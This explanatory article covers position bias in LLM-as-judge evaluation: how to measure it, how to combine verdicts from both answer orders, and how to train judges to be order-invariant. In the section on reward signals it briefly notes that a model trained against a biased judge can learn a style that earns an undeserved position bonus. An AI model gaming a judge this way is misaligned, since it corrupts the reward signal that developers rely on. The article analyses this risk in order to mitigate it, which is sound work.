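# Order-invariant AI judges: training methods and model architectures that remove the effect of answer order

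## How answer order enters a judge's verdict

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers from other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and simple programs can't grade open-ended questions, which have no answer key. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, called candidates, and names the better one. Some prompts also let it declare a tie.

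The verdict can depend on which candidate comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an open-ended question with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With GPT-3.5's answer in first place, GPT-4 called it more detailed and picked it. When the two answers changed places, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's. This tendency to prefer the candidate in a particular place, whatever its content, is position bias. (A judge may also prefer a particular name, such as "A", which is label bias.)

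Developers now use judges in bulk to rank models and select training data, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters*, so changed verdicts that would be harmless individually can matter. On a leaderboard, position bias can give a win to the model whose answer came first. In reinforcement learning, where the judge's verdict serves as the reward, the model learns from undeserved wins. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the bias is largest when the candidates are close in quality, as neighbors on a leaderboard, or two answers from the same model during training, often will be.

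A judge with a small average bias can still produce unreliable rankings, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average but each can change a ranking. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a related effect, the order of entries in a scoring rubric rather than the order of candidates. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest bias in that study, the top-ranked candidate changed in 21–38% of cases when the rubric's order was balanced instead of fixed.

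### Measuring order dependence

Suppose the judge sees candidate a first and candidate b second, and gives probability p to "the first one is better". Write s(a,b) for the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). A positive score favors the first-listed candidate and a negative score favors the second. Order invariance means that the judge chooses the same content however the candidates are ordered. For the score, this requires

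s(a,b) = −s(b,a).

This property is called antisymmetry. Swapping the candidates reverses the sign of the score and leaves its size unchanged. If s(a,b) is 1.2, the judge puts the probability that a is better at 77%. After the swap, s(b,a) should be −1.2, which gives the same probability. A judge can pick the same winner in both orders without being antisymmetric, as with scores of 1.2 and −0.3, but its confidence in that winner then depends on the order.

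Any pair of scores splits into two parts:

- preference for a over b = [s(a,b) − s(b,a)] / 2
- position effect = [s(a,b) + s(b,a)] / 2

Suppose s(a,b) = 1.5 and s(b,a) = 0.5, where a positive score favors the first-listed candidate. The judge prefers a by 0.5 but adds 1.0 for whichever candidate comes first, so it picks the first-listed one both times. In general, the verdict changes with the order when the position effect is larger in magnitude than the preference. This makes close pairs vulnerable. A score from a single order gives only the sum of the preference and the position effect, which isn't enough to separate them.

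Most studies record verdicts rather than scores. They match each verdict to the content it selected and then report some of the following:

- Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same content in both orders.
- The flip rate is the share on which it chooses different content.
- Consistent accuracy is the share on which it chooses the correct candidate in both orders.

For a judge that must pick a winner, consistency and flip rate add up to 100%. A simple identity also ties them to ordinary accuracy. Every pair falls into one of three groups: right in both orders, wrong in both orders, or flipped. On a flipped pair the judge chose each candidate once, and one of the two is correct, so exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) make the same observation in *Will the Judge Flip?*: on such pairs the accuracies in the two orders sum to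 one. Flipped pairs therefore earn half credit, pairs right in both orders earn full credit, and the rest earn none:

accuracy averaged over both orders = consistent accuracy + (flip rate / 2).

Published numbers match the identity. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. When it answered without written reasoning, the model had a consistency of 25.2%, hence a flip rate of 74.8%, and a consistent accuracy of 22.2%. The identity predicts an accuracy of 22.2 + 74.8/2 = 59.6%, which is the reported figure.

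The example also shows that an accuracy figure can hide inconsistency. A judge that always picks the first candidate scores 50% when both orders count, but its consistent accuracy is zero. Llama scores 59.6% even though it contradicts itself on about three pairs in four. It gives the same verdict in both orders on the remaining 25.2% of pairs, and most of those verdicts are right (22.2% of all pairs).

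When a method removes flips, a rise in consistent accuracy is weak evidence of better judgment. If a coin toss settled each of this judge's flipped pairs, the judge would become perfectly consistent and its expected consistent accuracy would rise from 22.2% to 59.6%, but its average accuracy would not change. Average accuracy improves only if the judge settles more than half of the flipped pairs correctly, or corrects pairs that it used to get wrong in both orders.

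The identity holds only if the judge picks one of the two answers every time, so ties and outputs with no readable choice break it. The same model's JudgeBench results in the same study do not fit the identity. A consistent accuracy of 6.1% and a consistency of 34.8% imply an accuracy of 38.7%, but the reported accuracy is 35.0%. Unreadable outputs would produce this kind of shortfall.

### The causal mask and the position encoding

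Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Tokens exchange information in a step called attention. Each token has three vectors for this step, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to add up those tokens' values.

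Nothing described so far depends on order, because a weighted sum is the same whichever term comes first. The network's other operations treat a token the same way at every position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that order can enter only through two parts of the attention step, the causal mask and the position encoding.

An attention mask determines which tokens can use information from which others. Under a causal mask, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If candidate a comes before candidate b, the model therefore builds its representation of a without any information from b, while its representation of b can depend on a. Swapping the candidates reverses these roles. The token that produces the verdict comes last and can use information from both candidates, but their representations already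 depend on the order.

The judge gets each token's position from the position encoding. Suppose the question takes up 50 tokens, each candidate answer takes up 200, and the verdict is at token 451. The second candidate is then 1 to 200 tokens before the verdict, and the first is 201 to 400 tokens before it.

Rotary position encoding, the most popular scheme, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Only the difference between the two angles affects how well a query matches a key, so the match depends on their content and the distance between the two tokens. Swapping the candidates changes a sentence's distance from the verdict, so the same sentence can receive a different weight. Wang and colleagues find that rotary encoding tends to favor nearby text while the causal mask tends to favor distant text, which makes the net direction of the bias hard to predict.

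To guarantee order invariance, an architecture must address both token positions and the causal mask. If the candidates can attend to each other freely but have consecutive positions, the model can still infer their order from the distances between tokens. If they share the same positions under an ordinary causal mask, the later candidate can still attend to the earlier one, but not the reverse. Any changes must apply only between candidates and preserve the word order within each one, because without it the model sees only a bag of words.

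The attention mask and the position encoding make answer order available to the model, but the learned weights determine how much the verdict depends on it. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues suspected that the bias might come from the training data or from the left-to-right architecture. Retraining a judge can make it less sensitive to order without changing the mask or the encoding, but it doesn't guarantee that order won't affect the verdict on a new pair of answers.

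### How often judges flip in 2026

Newer models still show position bias. In a benchmark by Lech Mazur (April 2026), judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model changed its preferred version when the order was swapped in 45% of decisive pairs, those where it picked a winner. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66%. For one story about a midnight bakery, it answered "1" in both orders, so it chose a different version each time. Averaged over models, judges picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

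These pairs are nearly identical by design, so the 45% is probably higher than the rate on ordinary comparisons. Models could also decline to choose, which complicates the ranking. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%. Mazur rates ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as the cleanest judges with solid coverage.

Shaik and colleagues tested whether ordinary randomness could explain the flips by running four small open-weight judges on 100 pairs each, with random sampling switched off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the candidates changed between 19 and 47 per judge.

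Awuni and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require repeated runs. If a judge has a fixed preference and picks its favorite with probability p, independently each time, it flips when the answers are swapped with probability 2p(1−p), which never exceeds 50%. Their panel of older open-weight judges flipped on 55.4% of pairs, and Google's Gemma 2 on 78.8%, rates that independent noise of this kind cannot produce. A judge that ignored content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would flip about as often as Gemma 2.

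| Judge | Candidates | Flip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model, April 2026 | Two light edits of one story | 45% of decisive pairs | Mazur |
| GPT-5.4 | Two light edits of one story | 66% of decisive pairs | Mazur |
| Gemma 2, Yi 1.5, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Answers to chat prompts | 78.8%, 53.4%, 47.3%, 42.1% | Awuni and colleagues |
| Three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 31.5–50.4% | Shaik and colleagues |
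| Three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 17.2–37.9% | Shaik and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answers | MT-Bench | 74.8% | Zheng, Yuan and colleagues |

Judges also differ in the strength and direction of the bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used verdicts from both answer orders to separate preference from position effect, assuming one constant position effect per judge. It compared three judges on pairs of news summaries, using a scale where zero means no bias and negative values indicate a bias toward the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored −0.11, GPT-4o-mini −0.57 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 −2.35.

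When shown each pair of summaries in both orders, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 68 and 38 pairs, respectively.

Mazur finds that judges favor the first answer, while Zhang and colleagues find that they favor the second. Differences in models and tasks may fully explain this, but the direction of the bias may also depend on the quality of the answers. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés and colors favored the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. If judges behave the same way, applying a constant correction to each judge would improve verdicts on some pairs and worsen them on others.

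Flip rates also depend on the prompt and the sample. Llama-3.1-8B flips on 74.8% of MT-Bench pairs in one row of the table, but Shaik and colleagues measured 19.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. They asked for brief reasoning before the verdict and kept only pairs on which all four judges gave valid output in both orders. The written reasoning probably explains much of the gap, since Zheng, Yuan and colleagues saw the rate fall to 31.8% when they let the model reason first. A method's effect on flips is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline that uses the same prompt and pairs.

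## Judging both orders and combining the verdicts

The usual way to reduce position bias is to run the judge twice, the second time with the answers in the opposite order, and combine the two verdicts. This works with any judge and needs no training, but it takes two calls instead of one. How much it helps depends on how the developer combines the verdicts, particularly when they disagree.

Let p_ab be the probability that the judge gives to "the first one is better" when candidate a comes first, and p_ba the same probability when b comes first. In the second run the first candidate is b, so the judge's probability for a is 1 − p_ba. A developer then has several options:

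- Average the probabilities. The combined probability that a is better is p = (p_ab + 1 − p_ba) / 2.
- Average the log-odds. Convert each probability for a into log-odds, average the two, and convert the result back into a probability.
- Apply a tie rule. Keep the winner if both orders agree on it, and otherwise declare a tie.
- Show one random order. A coin toss decides which candidate comes first, and the judge runs only once.

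Both kinds of averaging are forms of swap-and-average, and both make the result independent of the input order. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) points this out for averaged probabilities.

### What averaging keeps

The previous section split s(a,b), the judge's log-odds for the first-listed candidate, into a preference, which changes sign when the candidates are swapped, and a position effect, which stays the same. No other split has these properties. If s(a,b) = q + e, where q changes sign under a swap and e does not, then s(b,a) = −q + e, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives q = [s(a,b) − s(b,a)] / 2.

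In the second run, the log-odds in favor of a are −s(b,a). Averaging them with s(a,b) gives [s(a,b) − s(b,a)] / 2, which is exactly the preference. The position effect cancels even if its size differs from one pair to the next.

Suppose the judge prefers a by 0.4 in log-odds and adds 1.0 to whichever candidate comes first. When a comes first, its log-odds are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, a probability of 0.80. When b comes first, the log-odds for a are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, a probability of 0.35.

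| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | a wins, with probability 0.60 |
| Average the probabilities | a wins, with probability 0.58 |
| Tie rule | Tie |
| One random order | a or b, whichever the coin toss puts first |

When the judge has only two options, the two averages always pick the same winner, because the mean probability is above one half exactly when the preference is positive. They differ in how strong the preference is, since a mean probability of 0.58 corresponds to log-odds of 0.32 rather than 0.4. A large position effect pushes one of the two probabilities for answer a toward 1 and the other toward 0, so their mean moves toward one half.

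*OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges' rankings, gives the size of this shrinkage for candidates of nearly equal quality. The log-odds are multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the difference between a candidate's chances of beating an equally good opponent when shown first and when shown second. In the example, D is 0.46, so the log-odds are multiplied by 0.79 and fall from 0.4 to 0.32. The same shrinkage makes a biased judge look insensitive to quality. In one example in *OSCAR*, a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 4 gets a fitted sensitivity of only 0.08 when the model leaves out position.

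This matters for leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of winning. *DIAL* (2026) shows that averaged probabilities generally don't fit that model if the judge has a position effect, because the shrinkage depends on the quality gap. It instead estimates the position effect within the model and ranks candidates by the remaining scores.

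Averaging log-odds can let one overconfident run dominate the result. If a judge puts the probability of answer a at 0.999 in one order and 0.05 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 0.88, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.52. The more cautious figure seems better here, unless there is good reason to trust the judge's extreme probabilities.

Graded verdicts allow the same arithmetic. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", into numbers from +2 to −2. Half the difference between the two orders' scores gives the preference, and half their sum gives the position effect. The paper warns that the ends of the scale distort the result. Suppose the judge's true preference for a is 2 and first place adds 1. With a first, the score should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. With b first, the score is −1, so the computed preference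 is 1.5 instead of 2.

### Errors that survive averaging

The preference that remains after averaging can still be wrong, because a bias toward some feature of an answer moves with the answer when the order changes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured one such bias in five judges, a preference for answers formatted in markdown over plain prose with the same content. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 after averaging over both orders, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

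Position can also distort the preference directly, if some answers benefit more than others from coming first. Write g(a) for the bonus that a gets in first place and g(b) for the bonus that b gets there. If the judge's underlying preference for a is q, then s(a,b) = q + g(a) and s(b,a) = −q + g(b), and averaging the log-odds gives

q + [g(a) − g(b)] / 2.

Averaging the two orders cancels the bonus for being first only if it is the same for both answers. Otherwise, half the difference between the bonuses remains. Suppose q is 0.4 in favor of a, and first place adds 0.5 to a but 2.0 to b. The average is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35, so b wins. This verdict is order-invariant, but position bias still caused the error. *Fragile Preferences* found that the direction of position bias can depend on the quality of the options, which makes unequal bonuses plausible but doesn't show how large they are in ordinary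 judging.

### What the tie rule discards

The tie rule is the simplest option for the many judges that return only a verdict, without usable probabilities. But it throws out every verdict that changes when the answers are swapped, which can be most of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

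*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of combining a judge's results from both answer orders. One took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts. The other combined the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge and half credit for ties, combining the probabilities first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The two methods are equally accurate when the orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the orders disagreed.

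Combining first also made the judge's stated confidence worse, raising its mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it forced a winner on doubtful pairs. Keeping the averaged preference as a number instead of rounding it to a verdict gave about the same accuracy (73.2%) and a lower error (0.207–0.222).

*SCOPE* (2026) similarly uses the averaged probability as a graded alternative to a tie. It computes the entropy of that probability, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at one half, and treats pairs with high entropy as uncertain. In the worked example, the averaged probability of 0.58 has an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69. A judge that gave 0.58 in both orders would get the same entropy, so entropy can't distinguish a close call from a strong position effect.

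Soumik's comparison is the most direct evidence against the tie rule, but its scoring needs attention. It tested the rule on MT-Bench and LLMBar. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The figures below are percentages of verdicts that match the human or reference label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
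|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

On LLMBar, the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, Soumik counted a tie as correct only when the label was also a tie. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every disagreement between the orders counted as an error.

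For a judge that always picks a winner, this result follows from the identity in the previous section. With no credit for ties, the tie rule earns only the consistent accuracy, so accuracy falls by half the flip rate. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would correspond to a flip rate of about 22%. If ties earned half credit, the expected loss would be zero.

Soumik defends the strict scoring by arguing that real pipelines need a definite verdict. That is a good reason for such pipelines to avoid the tie rule, but they can still judge both orders, since averaging also gives a definite verdict.

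The MT-Bench gains have a similar explanation. About 24% of the human labels are ties, but four of the five judges declared ties on only 3–4% of pairs when they saw one order. The tie rule raised this to 13–21%, and some of the extra ties would match the labels. The fifth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, already declared ties on 24% of pairs and gained only 0.8 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a statistically significant gain.

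Two candidates can differ in quality even when a judge's verdict changes with their order. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed judges 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each containing a design from a published machine learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of individual judgments, but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It chose the original in exactly one order on 871 pairs (47%), and the tie rule would give no winner for any of these.

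To find out whether these were lucky guesses, the team collected 8,781 cases from 19 models in which the model was right in only one order. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared the reasoning behind each correct verdict with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and explained why it mattered. In another 14.4%, it pointed to the altered part of the design but gave a different reason, and in 0.1% it found no flaw. GPT-5.2 mostly agreed with these classifications on a sample of 160.

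The benchmark's design makes this success rate easier to reach. The planted change typically affected about 2% of the text, so a model explaining why it preferred the original had few other differences to mention. The audit also covered only the order in which the model was right. In some cases, the same model identified the flaw in one order and defended it in the other. Averaging recovers the right answer only if the judge is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the audit didn't test that.

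### When lost verdicts matter less

For rankings of many candidates, the tie rule may do much less harm than these results suggest. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts in both orders and used the results to rank the texts. Most of the verdicts that changed with the order were on pairs that human raters had scored close together. In the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong verdict on such a pair is nearly as likely as a right one, so it changes the fitted scores only a little, whereas a wrong verdict on a pair with a large gap changes them more.

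In an extreme case, Google's Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs in one set of texts, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs and reached 0.69. Across judges and datasets, consistency on the widest-gap pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking quality. For overall consistency, the correlation was 0.56, which wasn't statistically significant with only 12 data points.

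This is somewhat reassuring for a leaderboard of models with very different abilities, but less so for one whose top entries are nearly equal, or for training on individual comparisons between similar answers.

### Spending a fixed budget on different orders

Two runs give more information than one even when the order stays the same, so a fair test of balancing compares it with the same number of runs in a fixed order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports such a test for the order of scores in a rubric. Six judges read each item 10 times under one of three schemes: a balanced set of orders, 10 random orders, or one fixed order. The outcome measure was the correlation between the average score and human ratings.

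Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were not detectably worse in the other 4. The judges that improved were mainly those with a strong bias. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation on news summaries rose by 0.083, while Gemma-3-12B's on stories barely changed. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in 10 of the 12 combinations.

Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%, but this is a weak control because the judges ran without random sampling and gave nearly the same answer each time.

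The result for random orders only partly applies to pairs of candidates. Over ten reads, random orders are usually fairly balanced, but with two reads of one pair, two independently chosen orders are the same half the time, and the position effect remains. A developer who can run the judge twice per pair should therefore use each order once. With one run per pair and many pairs, random order is a reasonable choice, since the position effects tend to cancel across the whole set.

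Order can have a larger effect when a judge compares more answers. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the most factually reliable of four answers and combined the results from seven orders. Accuracy on 300 questions rose from 84.2% to 89.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 78.0% to 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The baseline judged each question once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the order from the effect of six extra judgments.

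### Order errors in a reward signal

Suppose a developer trains a model by having a judge compare the model's answers with a reference answer, and the judge adds 1.0 to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the model's answer always comes first, it wins whenever its quality advantage over the reference is above −1.0. Answers with advantages of −0.6 and 0.4 both win, although only the second is better than the reference. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reduce this error, because it is systematic.

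Randomizing the order removes the built-in advantage but adds noise. Each of the two answers now wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, so both earn an average reward of one half. The reward no longer favors the model over the reference, but its average is still the same for any answer within 1.0 of the reference.

Using the judge's probability as the reward recovers some of the difference. The better answer gets 0.80 or 0.35 depending on the order, with a mean of 0.58. The worse one gets 0.60 or 0.17, with a mean of 0.38. Judging in a single random order therefore moves each reward about 0.22 above or below its mean, which is more than the average difference of 0.20 between the answers. This noise averages out over many comparisons, but that takes more samples, while running both orders each time removes it immediately.

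A fixed position does less harm under some training methods. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, which removes any bonus that all the answers share. In the example, the probabilities with the model's answer always first are 0.80 and 0.60, and subtracting their average keeps the difference between them. With win-or-lose verdicts, that difference disappears when both answers win, because they receive the same reward.

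A bonus that depends on the answer's content is more worrying, because the model can learn to increase it. If answers in a certain style benefit more from first place, training with the model's answer always first rewards that style by the full extra bonus. The formula for unequal bonuses implies that averaging the log-odds over both orders only halves this incentive.

These effects follow from the arithmetic rather than from the results of training runs. For rubric scores, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the top candidate changed for 15–41% of prompts across all its judges and datasets. This suggests how often training could reward a different answer, but the study did not train a model to measure the effect.

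### Correcting a single order with a fitted term

If the position effect is about the same for every pair, a developer can estimate it once and subtract it instead of judging each pair twice. Liusie and colleagues estimate it using the fact that two texts drawn at random have an expected quality difference of zero. An unbiased judge should therefore give the first text an average probability of about 0.5 of being better, and any departure from 0.5 measures the position effect.

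For Mistral-7B the average was 0.51, so it needed almost no correction. For Llama2-7B it was 0.78, or log-odds of 1.27, and the correction in effect subtracts 1.27 from the log-odds of every comparison. If Llama2-7B gives the first text a probability of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.39, the corrected score is only 0.12 and the two texts are nearly tied. If it gives the first text 0.70, the corrected score is −0.42 and the second text wins.

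The correction greatly improved Llama2-7B's rankings but made little difference to Mistral's. With the same total number of calls, corrected single-order comparisons ranked texts about as well as comparisons in both orders. They often did better when the total was small, probably because judging each pair only once left calls for new pairs, and sometimes did slightly worse when it was larger.

The method needs the judge's probabilities and a set of comparisons in which answer order is unrelated to quality. If the stronger system's answers always came first, the average would reflect both their quality and the position effect, and subtracting it would remove a real advantage.

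The correction also assumes that one number describes a judge's order bias on every task, and recent results cast doubt on this. In Brocai and Becker's experiments, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts on the readability of school texts favored the text shown first, compared with only 3% on student essays. A correction fitted on the readability task would have made the bias on essays worse.

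Even within one task, a judge may favor the first answer in some flipped verdicts and the second in others, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in the summary comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. No single constant can correct both kinds of flip. A fitted constant therefore suits large rankings on a single task better than verdicts on individual pairs, and a developer should refit it whenever the task changes.

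### Interleaving the answers

An older method, PORTIA, changes the prompt so that neither answer comes entirely before the other. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it cuts each answer into the same number of segments at sentence boundaries and alternates them, starting with the first segment of a, then the first segment of b, and so on. Corresponding segments are then next to each other, and swapping the answers moves each segment by about one segment rather than by a whole answer.

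PORTIA first splits each answer into segments of roughly equal length and runs the judge twice, once with answer a first in each pair of segments and once with answer b first. If the two verdicts agree, PORTIA returns that verdict. If they disagree, it searches for the split that gives corresponding segments the most word overlap, then runs the judge in both orders again. If the verdicts still disagree, PORTIA returns no verdict.

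For judges that chose a winner directly, consistency rose from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4, from 78.1% to 88.6% for GPT-3.5, and from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2. Part of the increase comes from the second attempt, because a procedure that retries after a disagreement and stops at the first agreement will look more consistent even if the new cuts don't help.

PORTIA checked both orders at every stage, so it did not reduce the number of calls to a given judge. It saved money by making a cheaper judge usable. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of comparisons at about a tenth of the cost.

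## Supervised training on swapped comparisons

Judging both orders doubles the computation needed for every verdict. A developer who can retrain the judge may instead train it once to be less sensitive to order, then run it once per pair. The simplest method, swap augmentation, changes only the training data. It adds a copy of each comparison with the candidates exchanged, so that the same answer wins in both positions.

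### Swapping one training record

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used swap augmentation to train judges from Vicuna, an open chat model. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and explained the scores, and the smaller models learned to imitate its output.

In one record, the question is how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys would have made if they had added two more to the two they released. One candidate answer is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". To make the swapped copy, the developer exchanges the candidates, their scores and every reference to them in the explanation.

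| Part of the record | Original | Swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | "4" | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" |
| Second candidate | "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | "4" |
| Scores | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |
| Explanation | Assistant 2 is incomplete, Assistant 1 is accurate | Assistant 1 is incomplete, Assistant 2 is accurate |

For the last row, a program must swap "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" at the same time. If it changes every "Assistant 1" to "Assistant 2" and then every "Assistant 2" to "Assistant 1", only "Assistant 1" remains. It must also change phrases like "the first answer" and "the latter", which a search for the names would miss.

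If the developer swaps the candidates and scores but leaves the explanation unchanged, the copy gives the second candidate, "4", a score of 10, followed by an explanation that Assistant 2's answer is incomplete. Across the training set, half of the explanations would describe the wrong candidate. Because the judge can't distinguish originals from copies, it could do no better than assign the names at random.

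Zhu and colleagues' judges give their scores before their explanations, so most of the damage would be limited to the explanations. The damage would be greater for a judge that reasons before its verdict. The verdict would follow from the reasoning in the original records but contradict it in the swapped copies, so training would teach the judge to ignore its reasoning.

Correct swapping also keeps the judge from learning the teacher's position bias. GPT-4, the teacher, kept its verdict on only 85.8% of Zhu and colleagues' validation pairs when the answers switched positions. If GPT-4 picked the wrong answer because it came first, the swapped copy names the same wrong winner in second position. The error remains in the training set as noise, but it doesn't teach the judge to prefer either position.

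### One random order or both

A variant that takes less compute shows each comparison in only one order, chosen at random. The training set stays the same size, and the preferred answer comes first about half the time. Including both orders balances every pair exactly but doubles the number of examples in each epoch (one pass through the data).

The difference shrinks if training lasts several epochs and the developer tosses the coin again in each one. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tests this form of augmentation on questions with several options. For pairs, the chance that a comparison has appeared in only one order after E epochs is 2^(1−E), which is 50% after two epochs and 12.5% after four. If the developer tosses the coin only once, each pair keeps its order throughout, and the judge can memorize "the first one" as the answer to that pair. (The developers of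 J1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, compared single-order and both-order data directly; the next section gives their results.)

### Why symmetric data helps, and where its guarantee ends

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct verdict. Suppose that a is the better candidate. With the preference q and position effect e from the previous section, the log-odds in favor of a are q + e when a comes first and q − e when it comes second. The average loss over the two copies is therefore

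½ ln(1 + e^−(q+e)) + ½ ln(1 + e^−(q−e)),

where the base of each power is the constant 2.718 rather than the position effect. The function ln(1 + exp(−z)) is convex, so this average is never below ln(1 + exp(−q)), the loss of a judge with the same preference and no position effect.

The judge from the previous section, with a preference of 0.4 and a position effect of 1.0, has a loss of 0.22 when a comes first and 1.04 when a comes second, an average of 0.63. Without the position effect, the loss would be 0.51 in both orders. Any position effect makes the fit to symmetric data worse, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect optimization, the best-fitting judge is order-invariant. This also holds when labels are noisy. If 70% of graders prefer a, the best-fitting judge assigns a 70% probability to a in both orders.

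Real training stops short of that limit, and it penalizes small position effects only weakly. A small position effect e adds about e²p(1−p)/2 to the average loss, where p is the judge's probability for a without the effect. For a close pair with a preference of 0.05 and a position effect of 0.1, swapping the answers flips the verdict, but the extra loss is only about 0.001.

The loss also covers only the training pairs, so the judge may still use order on new pairs. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) tested FlanT5-11B, a Google model whose training included multiple-choice exams. They measured how far its probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the order of the options changed. The shift was 0.10–0.21 on three sets of multiple-choice questions and 0.38–0.44 when the model compared pairs of summaries. They suggest that the exam training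 taught the model to ignore order only on that kind of task.

With longer lists, training can cover only a small share of the possible orders, because even ten documents can be arranged in 3.6 million ways. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) trained models to rank search results and found that performance declined substantially from the first input position to the last. Random reordering during training reduced this decline but did not remove it.

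### Training with and without the swapped copies

Three studies trained a judge both with and without swapped copies. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on 3,500 records. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 preference records, plus about 8,500 in which the worse answer looks more appealing. *DashArena* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of interactive data dashboards on 255 pairs. In the table, accuracy means agreement with each test's reference verdicts, which came from GPT-4 for Zhu and colleagues and from people for *DashArena*. HHH is a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

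| Study | Test | Consistency, without → with swapping | Accuracy, without → with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Own validation set | 73.5% → 78.9% | 75.9% → 76.5% |
| *DashArena* | Dashboards | 83.8% → 93.9% | 78.8% → 79.8% |
| Park and colleagues | LLMBar | 88.5% → 91.9% | 76.4% → 81.4% |
| Park and colleagues | HHH | 93.2% → 90.0% | 88.5% → 88.7% |
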